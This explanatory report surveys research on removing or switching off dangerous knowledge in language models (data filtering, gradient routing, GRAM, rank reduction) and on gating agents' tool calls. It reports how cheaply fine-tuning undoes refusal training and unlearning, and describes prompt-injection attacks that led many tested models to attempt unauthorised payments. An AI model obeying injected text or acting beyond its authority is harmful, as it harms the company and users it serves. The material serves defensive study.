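They filtered in two stages. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 papers on the unwanted subject, and simple software searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest to determine which to remove, since a word such as "pathogen" also appears in harmless text. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

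The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. This came to 8.42% of the main stage of training and 9.36% of a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The filtered models scored low on WMDP biology, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

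However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, such as a paper that a user pastes in or a search tool finds, because it has learned to read and reason about scientific text in general. If the diagnostics company gave its assistant a filtered model and a library of virology papers, the model could look up what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts the internal activity that dangerous text produces, helped against this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

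### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is crude because a harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph, and short passages can teach a model a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English documents and released in 2019, learned some French from fragments quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier identifies the medical tokens. The stronger of their two methods replaces each one with a blank marker, which training skips. The other leaves the tokens visible as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

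To express the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to become equally bad at medicine. If training on filtered data with computation $C$ gives a prediction error of $L$ on medical text, and training on unfiltered data reaches the same error with computation $C_0$, the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. $S$ grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their written answers were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

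The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how inefficiently a model learns medicine from filtered data. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on medical papers trains it directly on the missing data, and so needs far less computation than this number might suggest. Rathi and Radford found that, at the largest size, a model with token filtering needed 13 times as much medical text as one with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than *Deep Ignorance* reports.

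### Filtered protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and help biologists make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and a common safeguard has been to filter viral proteins out of the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard's durability in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

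Researchers trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral sequences and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The estimate excludes the work of finding the sequences, but most are public.

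Fine-tuning a filtered model to match the unfiltered one took three to six times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also put them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though they trained only one model of each kind and did not test other designs.

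### Training against the subject

In DETER (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), developers filter the training data and also use some of the removed documents as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi again used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

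They compared this with three alternatives by counting how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models. They applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
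| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, DETER took about 20 times as much text to undo as document filtering alone, with little effect on general performance. It reduced biology performance less than token filtering did. The advantage was smaller on medical questions, where models with DETER and models with token filtering did about equally well by the end of the longest attacks.

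Glarou and Jaggi leave open why DETER works. The model may retain less medical knowledge, or its internal organisation may make medicine harder to learn. They also note that an attack using 2.09 million tokens is small, at about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

### What it costs to restore the ability

All these safeguards can be compared by how much text and computation it takes to restore the ability. The table converts computation into dollars at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, about $3.30 for a billion billion arithmetic operations. The figures for the DETER experiments use the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The *Deep Ignorance* figure is Maiwald and colleagues' own estimate, at slightly different prices.

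| Safeguard | Parameters | Text needed to undo it | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (Łucki and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10 harmless samples for most of the score | Negligible |
| RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10 harmless samples for most of the score | Negligible |
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens on the subject | About $50 |
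| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Up to about 1.3 billion tokens of viral proteins | $47–79 |
| Document filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens on the subject | 0.2 cents |
| Token filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 230,000 tokens on the subject | 0.5 cents |
| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens on the subject | 4 cents |

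The two results for document filtering of language models differ by a factor of 3,000 in tokens. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion for Glarou and Jaggi's model, so there was far more lost knowledge to restore. O'Brien and colleagues also tested answers to questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers. A model can improve at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written. Comparisons between methods are therefore most reliable within the same experiment.

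The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same amount of fine-tuning made up a smaller share of it. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data.

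At these sizes, computation costs too little to stop an attacker, who mainly has to collect suitable text and learn how to fine-tune a model. An attacker can undo refusal training, unlearning or filtering with enough effort, and the better methods require more of it. The three have no fixed ranking, since refusal training held up slightly better than RMU against fine-tuning on ten harmless samples, and some newer unlearning methods resist retraining on part of the forget set.

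There is a good argument, though, that filtering differs in kind from refusal training and many forms of unlearning. An attacker can undo those with text unrelated to the dangerous subject, because the knowledge is already in the weights. Undoing filtering generally takes text about the subject itself. An attacker who has to supply the missing facts must already have them, so the model provides less uplift. If the facts are secret or hard to find, the attacker may not be able to restore them at all. The difference also matters when people can use a model only through its developer's service, because a jailbreak can bring out knowledge that refusal training has hidden but not facts that the model never learned.

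This argument is convincing for individual facts, such as an unpublished laboratory result. It is weaker for skills, which a model can partly build from related knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on experiments with non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead, so the missing viral data still mattered.

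Much of the knowledge that worries developers is public, so an attacker can find the text that was filtered out. The practical benefit of filtering it is that the attacker has to do more work. The extra work can be considerable for a novice, who may not know which papers matter or how to train a model on them, but it would be minor for a state laboratory.

### Lost knowledge and wrong labels

Removing a dangerous subject usually damages knowledge of closely related subjects. RMU left Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and computer science largely intact but greatly reduced its scores in virology and computer security. This is partly because the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, which gave little information about which related knowledge to keep. Older methods did much more damage. Doshi and Stickland found that using one of them, LLMU, to remove WMDP biology knowledge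 cut Llama 3 8B's general knowledge score from 65.1% to 51.2%.

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because the model learns from any dangerous document the classifier misses and loses useful material when it flags a harmless one. In the final training stage of *Deep Ignorance*, the word search flagged 9.36% of documents but the classifier judged only 4.96% to be dangerous, so the stricter filter probably removed nearly as much harmless text as dangerous text. With DETER, wrongly flagging harmless text can do more damage because training may actively make the model worse at that text.

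Labeling tokens is harder still, because "virus" can be a medical term in one sentence and a computing term in another. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if developers set it to remove more text and can do more training. The filter then removes more of both the dangerous and the harmless material. Developers also can't tell from labels which text teaches a skill. A document may help a model learn medicine without containing any medical facts, and a classifier for medical content will keep it.

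A model that lacks knowledge may still answer questions that require it. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, which could hurt a patient who trusted them. Developers can train such a model to refuse medical questions, and this training worked better with token filtering than with no filtering. After the same training, models with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer might not be able to make one answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

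The most serious drawback is that removing knowledge also takes it away from people who need it for good reasons. Li, Pan and colleagues warn that unlearning may hinder people who defend computer networks as much as those who attack them. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss. Filtering virology out of the training data would make the diagnostics company's assistant safer if a malicious employee used it, but nearly useless to the scientists designing the company's tests.

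One remedy is to keep an unrestricted model for approved users. A developer who uses unlearning can keep the original weights for this purpose, but one who filters the training data has to train a second model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. Techniques such as gradient routing aim to avoid this expense by training a single model that stores knowledge of the dangerous subject in a part of the network that developers can remove.

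## Building models whose abilities can be switched off

The diagnostics company's scientists need an assistant that knows virology, but its accounts department doesn't, so permanently removing the subject would suit only the accounts department. A developer could train a separate model for each group on differently filtered data, but the cost grows with the number of groups. Four sensitive subjects give $2^4 = 16$ combinations, so offering all of them would take 16 training runs. The developer would then have to keep 16 models running, some of them for very few customers.

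In branching, the developer trains one model without the sensitive subjects, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on one of those subjects. This avoids most of the training needed to build each model from scratch, but the developer still has to run several models. Gradient routing needs only one because it keeps each subject in its own part of a single network.

### Gradient routing

During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly larger. The result is the weight's gradient, and training moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinarily any example can move any weight, so knowledge of viruses spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified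 form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mu(z) \odot \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $L(z)$ is the model's error on it, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mu(z)$ is the mask, a list of multipliers that are usually 0 or 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that each gradient is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. For example, if a network has two weights with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1, an ordinary step lowers the weights by 0.04 and 0.02. If virology text has the mask $(0, 1)$, training on it changes only the second weight. The model still uses both weights to make its prediction.

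In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the list that the model passes from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once labelled examples have trained some weights on a subject, those weights also help to predict unlabelled text about it. This leaves less error for training to correct, so the other weights learn less about the subject.

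Absorption could therefore limit the damage from missed labels, which make filtering less effective. When Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a small model and labelled only some of them, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

The method was imprecise on a larger model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to one region of the network. When they deleted the region, the prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion initially damaged general ability more than biology. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore its virology ability by training it on two biology papers. The error stayed 0.18 above its original level on biology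 papers but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the method, *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that their first version hurt performance a lot and expected better results from masking the gradients of the weights directly.

### Missed labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, took that step with a method called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training text in three ways:

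- Text that a classifier confidently labels as the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as something else passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text, which may include missed examples, trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

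To test what happens when labelling misses some examples, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish ability. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, though even the largest model tested was tiny.

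In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed articles on biology, and the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance, so a higher number means the model is worse at the subject.

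| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, though, it removed four percentage points more biology but did 31 points more damage to the neighbouring subjects, which many developers would consider a poor trade. Shilov and colleagues reply that larger models learn from very few examples, so the documents a filter misses would do more harm at full scale.

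After SGTM, the model's biology ability was about as hard to restore as after filtering. Fine-tuning on biology text returned the ability to its original level after 13 million tokens with RMU, 85 million with the weak filter, and 92 million with either the strict filter or SGTM.

SGTM worked less well as a switch. To offer biology to approved users, a developer needs a model that is good at biology before the deletion, but this one already had an 85% penalty at that point. A looser version, which let biology text update more of the shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, so it kept somewhat more biology ability than the filtered models did.

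### Core and auxiliary modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is the method that Roland and colleagues designed for switching. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which holds much of what the model knows. GRAM keeps a large block as the core and adds a smaller one, an auxiliary module, for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

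$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activity entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if block $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. Suppose the core contributes 2.0 to one number in the activity, the virology module 0.7, and the cybersecurity module −0.3. The layer passes on 2.0 with both modules off, 2.7 with only the virology module on, and 2.4 with both on.

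Training handles text in batches, and each batch has a label that determines which blocks take part and which weights change:

| Batch | Blocks in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text, usually | Core | All shared weights, including the core |
| General text, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core and one random module | Shared weights and that module |
| Virology, with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ | Core and virology module | Shared weights and the virology module |
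| Virology, otherwise | Core and virology module | The virology module only |

Occasionally switching on a random module during training trains the core to work with modules on or off. The setting $p_{\text{as}}$ controls how much the shared weights learn from sensitive text. A higher value makes the model better at virology with the module on, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off.

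### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure all this with a compute ratio. They record how the prediction error of an ordinary model, the baseline, falls on each subject during training, and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ that gives the error on subject $i$ after $s$ steps. Read backwards, the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. The ratio for a model $M$ is

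$$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_{\text{BL}}, D_i))}$$

where $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the model's final error on the subject and $M_{\text{BL}}$ is the baseline. Suppose the baseline finishes after 20,000 steps with an error of 2.5 on virology papers. Another model has an error of 2.8, which the baseline had reached by step 8,000. The second model's compute ratio is 8,000/20,000, or 0.4.

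Much of a model's improvement on any subject comes from ordinary words and grammar, which it can learn elsewhere, so a ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that the model has learned 40% of virology. In a trial with children's stories sorted by topic, filtered models scored 0.78 on topics left out of their training data. The ratio for a removed subject is therefore informative only when compared with the ratio for a filtered model.

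By that standard, GRAM did well in the same trial. It scored 0.77 on topics whose module was off and 0.95 on those whose module was on, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 for filtering. After a little fine-tuning on the missing topics, their scores rose to 0.86 with GRAM and 0.87 with filtering, while with an unlearning method called MaxEnt they recovered almost completely, to 0.98. Given the opening of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound, the GRAM model wrote that he met a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and that he found tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

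### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which is harmless, stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software.

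GRAM closely matched filtering on general text and on individual subjects, whether the subject's module was on or off. Filtering took five times as much computation because it needed a separate model for each of five combinations. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, even when the simulated attacker trained on the same 500,000 tokens up to 200 times. The same attack mostly reversed MaxEnt.

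FT-LoRA, a simpler method, did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. It trains a general model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. This weakens the case for GRAM, since a developer could train these add-ons without changing the long and expensive first stage of training. But when Roland and colleagues turned on all four subjects together, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, while FT-LoRA got worse at every subject. One GRAM model can therefore offer all 16 combinations of subjects, although Roland and colleagues don't yet know why its modules combine so well.

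GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding half of the labels from 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text and scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to exclude. GRAM trained every block on the unlabelled text and scored 0.60, which suggests that absorption moved much of the knowledge into the modules. It scored slightly lower than filtering on general text (0.96 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary block to 1.25% to get this result, so a developer can't assume that one design suits every data set.

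### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with virology on and the other subjects off, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the missing subjects but kept up with it on general text. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve mainly by learning how language works, which general text also teaches, while larger ones learn more facts that appear only in texts on the subject.

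Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but some of that improvement comes from the design of the test. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens for fine-tuning. That was about 22% of the text on each subject in the 50-million-parameter model's full training set, but only about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker with a library of papers could use far more text, and the experiment doesn't show how well the larger models would resist such an attack.

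The result for the largest model is uncertain for another reason. Roland and colleagues trained it only once, and they changed how GRAM combines gradients from different batches. Its virology score was above the trend, which they attribute to failing to lower a setting to match that change.

One module per subject is practical for a few broad subjects but would not work for millions of small ones, such as individual articles that a publisher might want withdrawn. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles separately. Every layer has 500 neurons (processing units) that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article uses 100 from the pool, which a random-number generator picks starting from the article's title.

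Two articles share only 1.25 of these neurons on average, but each neuron is used for about 75,000 articles. Facts from one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons because fewer other articles interfere with them there. When Ghosal and colleagues turned off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept those repeated in other articles.

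### Cutting a model down to rank g

GRAM requires training a new model with modules from the start. Rauba and colleagues tried to make an existing model adjustable. They define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach. A rule called the allocator turns signals $s(x)$ about a request $x$, such as its wording or the user's role, into a privilege level, $g = \phi(s(x))$. Code called the enforcer then reduces the model's weights to that level before the model answers.

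The enforcer works on the tables of weights inside the network. A layer multiplies its incoming list of numbers by such a table, $W$. Rauba and colleagues replace $W$ with the product of two tables, $B$ and $A$, and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

$$W(g) = B_g A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)} A_{(i,:)}$$

The number $g$ is the maximum rank of the resulting table, which limits how many independent patterns the layer can produce. For a tiny layer, let

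$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 1)$ at both full rank and rank 1. The input $(0, 1)$ gives $(3, 0)$ at full rank but $(2, 1)$ at rank 1. The rank-1 layer is therefore correct on the first input but gives the same output for both. Raising $g$ back to 2 restores the original behaviour.

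Cutting an ordinary model this way ruins it. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model's tables at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank in every step, so that the model learned to work at all ranks. They then gave Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, simple puzzles of varying difficulty. At low rank, the model could still solve the easy puzzles but not the hard ones. The table compares four allocation rules on two kinds of puzzle: checking whether brackets match, and checking whether a string of letters contains a shorter string. Results are averaged over three accuracy targets.

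| Rule | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average rank | Strings: accuracy | Strings: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| One rank chosen in advance | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Start low, rise while the model is unsure | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |

The last rule saves the most rank for its accuracy, but it gives more of the model to harder requests, whoever sends them. A difficult question about modifying a virus would therefore get more than an easy one about invoices. To control access, the allocator would need a signal that the user can't set, such as a verified role.

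A single rank for the whole model also can't separate one subject from another, and Rauba and colleagues don't claim that a given rank corresponds to a given skill. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, they lowered the rank of one part at a time and tested the model on school and university subjects. Most cuts had little effect, but a few clearly hurt performance in particular subjects. They then used an automated search to combine several cuts to suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together. They report no loss in computer science, mathematics or physics, the other subjects they tested.

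They also checked whether a lower rank removes an ability or hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore a bracket puzzle and write a poem about the moon, and trained a simple classifier to find the puzzle's answer in the model's internal activity. At rank 512 and above, the classifier usually found it, so the model had computed an answer it didn't give. At rank 64 and below, the classifier did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the reduced model no longer computes the answer, at least for bracket puzzles. The evidence is weaker for chemistry in Qwen, where the cuts affected only a few places in the network.

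Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated questions can't recover a suppressed ability unless the system raises the rank. But they also warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover it, and that the method doesn't guarantee safety on its own. It is safer to rely on the warning because, although a lower rank limits what each layer can compute, the network may still have another way to produce the answer.

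### Are these switches object capabilities?

A module switch has some of the advantages of an object capability. The operator's code sets the switch, so nobody can persuade the model to turn on its virology module, provided the code doesn't base the setting on the user's text. New deployments can start with every module off, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Roland and colleagues also replaced the on/off switch with a dial from 0 to 1. Performance on the subject rose steadily as they turned it up, while general performance stayed level. The dial resembles attenuation but is much less selective. The limited payer in the accounting example can approve one payment and refuse another, whereas a virology module set to 0.5 is worse at all of virology, including vaccines.

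The parts of a network are less isolated from each other than objects, which interact only through messages. GRAM's core and modules add their outputs to the same list of numbers and learn together. In the 800-million-parameter test, half of the batches on sensitive subjects also updated the shared weights. On the children's stories, raising the share of such batches that did so from none to all improved the score on topics from 0.88 to 1.04 with the module on, but also raised it from 0.69 to 0.89 with the module off. A developer has to choose how much knowledge leaks into the core, and even the strictest setting left the model less competent on the topics it was meant to keep.

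A network also has no unforgeable references. A program that lacks a reference to the ledger can't construct one, but a model without its virology module can regain some of that ability through fine-tuning or use a paper pasted into the prompt. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, anyone who can run the code and knows an article's title can work out which neurons to turn on. The title works like the file name in Hardy's compiler story, and any protection has to come from the software that decides whether to accept a title.

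Overlap between skills is a harder problem because better engineering may not solve it. Cloud and colleagues note that knowledge of biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, and that removing one ability may necessarily harm another. Ghosal and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they removed individual articles from a model. The model could still predict some facts that had appeared in only the removed article, and so could a model trained without that article. A language model can sometimes infer information it was never given, whereas an object in Miller's model can't read the payroll without a path to it.

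Finally, anyone with the complete weights, such as a thief, holds every grant, because they can turn on any module or restore the full rank. The switch therefore protects a model that people use through its developer's service, where they can't change the code. Before releasing a model's weights publicly, the developer would have to delete the modules, which would leave recipients with something close to a filtered model.

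An administrator can read the code that sets the switch, but only tests can show how much capability the model loses when a module is off. Researchers have run those tests on small models. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, which takes roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold for presuming systemic risk at $10^{25}$ operations, more than 3,000 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured prediction error. Shilov and colleagues did too, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues have not tested what happens when a developer goes on to train a GRAM model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, as every commercial developer would. That later training could strengthen or weaken the separation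 between the core and the modules.

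## Restricting an agent's tools and checking each call

The diagnostics company's assistant needs only ordinary office skills to send €40,000 to a fraudster, and no developer would remove those skills. The company can instead use ordinary code to limit the assistant's authority, without changing the model.

### The path of a tool call

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, use the term "interpreter" for the part of the scaffold that carries out the model's commands. Suppose the fraudster's email has worked and the assistant writes:

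```
pay(account = "ACCT-999", amount = 40000)
```

The company can stop this call at six points:

1. Tool list: the interpreter looks for `pay` among the tools the company has installed, and the call fails if it isn't there.
2. Argument format: the interpreter checks that the amount is a number and the account is text. The fraudster's account passes, because it is a perfectly valid account.
3. Policy check: code compares the values with the company's rules, such as a list of approved accounts.
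4. Human approval: the program pauses and shows the call to an employee.
5. Credential: the program attaches a key that identifies it to the accounting system. If the key only permits reading invoices, the accounting system refuses the payment.
6. Sandbox: the tool's own code runs in a restricted environment, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach.

The order varies between products, and many agents lack some of these steps. The sandbox matters most when someone else wrote the tool. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code does that, but it also sends the size of the text to an outside server, which a policy check on the call's arguments would not detect.

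### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

An agent that falls for a prompt injection is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A fraudster who lacks authority to make payments supplies text that an authorized assistant turns into a payment order. The accounting system then checks only whether the assistant may make payments.

A programmer could rewrite the compiler, but the assistant is harder to repair. A model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the fraudster's email as one sequence of tokens, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell them apart. Training can make a model less likely to follow the instructions in such an email, but some attempts will still succeed.

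*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action when injected text presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models did so in 19% of trials on average. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high-volume work, did so in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Cruder instructions worked much less well on at least some models. Mistral Large's rate was 3% with crude instructions and 46% with more plausible ones. One person wrote all the test cases, so the rates for working agents could be quite different. Still, 19% is far too high for an agent that handles money without other checks.

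### Choosing tools and authorising calls

A tool list defines in advance which tools an agent has, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its actual values, may go ahead. A support agent that issues refunds must have a refund tool on its list, and if no code checks the amount and destination of each refund, the model alone determines both.

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none had fixed code that checked each call's values against a policy and refused anything the policy didn't permit. In a mock shop, LangChain's standard path carried out an order to redirect the shop's earnings to an attacker's account.

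The finding concerns default settings, and developers can add their own checks. Stripe's keys can also restrict the kinds of operation an agent may perform, but the toolkit forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model wrote them. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may run additional checks.

The paper's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that stands between the model and its tools and applies five checks in order:

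1. Scope: the policy must name the tool.
2. Authorisation: restricted arguments, such as the account, must have values from an approved list.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, a call with lasting effects must come with a trusted one-time key, which helps to prevent a repeated call from paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

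The operator writes the policy beforehand, and it must not depend on any model's output. Otherwise, the injected text that changed the account in the call could also add that account to the approved list.

ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempts to bypass it. Mellafe Zuvic then gave an attacking model 40 tries and told it the reason for each refusal. Twenty-nine of those tries were real unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

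These tests are small. If attempts were independent, a gate that let through almost 10% of them would have a 5% chance of stopping 29 in a row, and a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. ScopeGate's code is better evidence, because it is short and fixed and a programmer can read it.

The fixed set did expose a bug in an early version. Many programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A payment of NaN is not greater than the ceiling, so the early version let it through. The limited payer in the accounting example would have the same flaw, and subtracting NaN from its budget would turn the budget into NaN. It would then allow a payment of any positive amount to an approved account.

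### Capping the day's losses

Suppose the company also sells test kits in the United States and lets an agent issue refunds. It allows at most $200 per refund and ten refunds a day, to verified accounts only:

```
check_refund(account, amount, currency):
    if account not in verified_accounts: refuse
    if currency != "USD": refuse
    if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 < amount <= 200): refuse
    if refunds_today >= 10: refuse
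    refunds_today = refunds_today + 1
    allow
```

The most the company can lose through refunds in a day is

$$L_{\max} = 10 \times \$200 = \$2{,}000$$

The calculation doesn't depend on any assumption about the model. An attacker who controls everything the model writes can cause a loss of at most $2,000, and can profit only by controlling a verified account. The daily count is essential because an agent that made one $200 refund a second would reach $2,000 in ten seconds. ScopeGate's five checks don't include such a count, so the company would have to add it.

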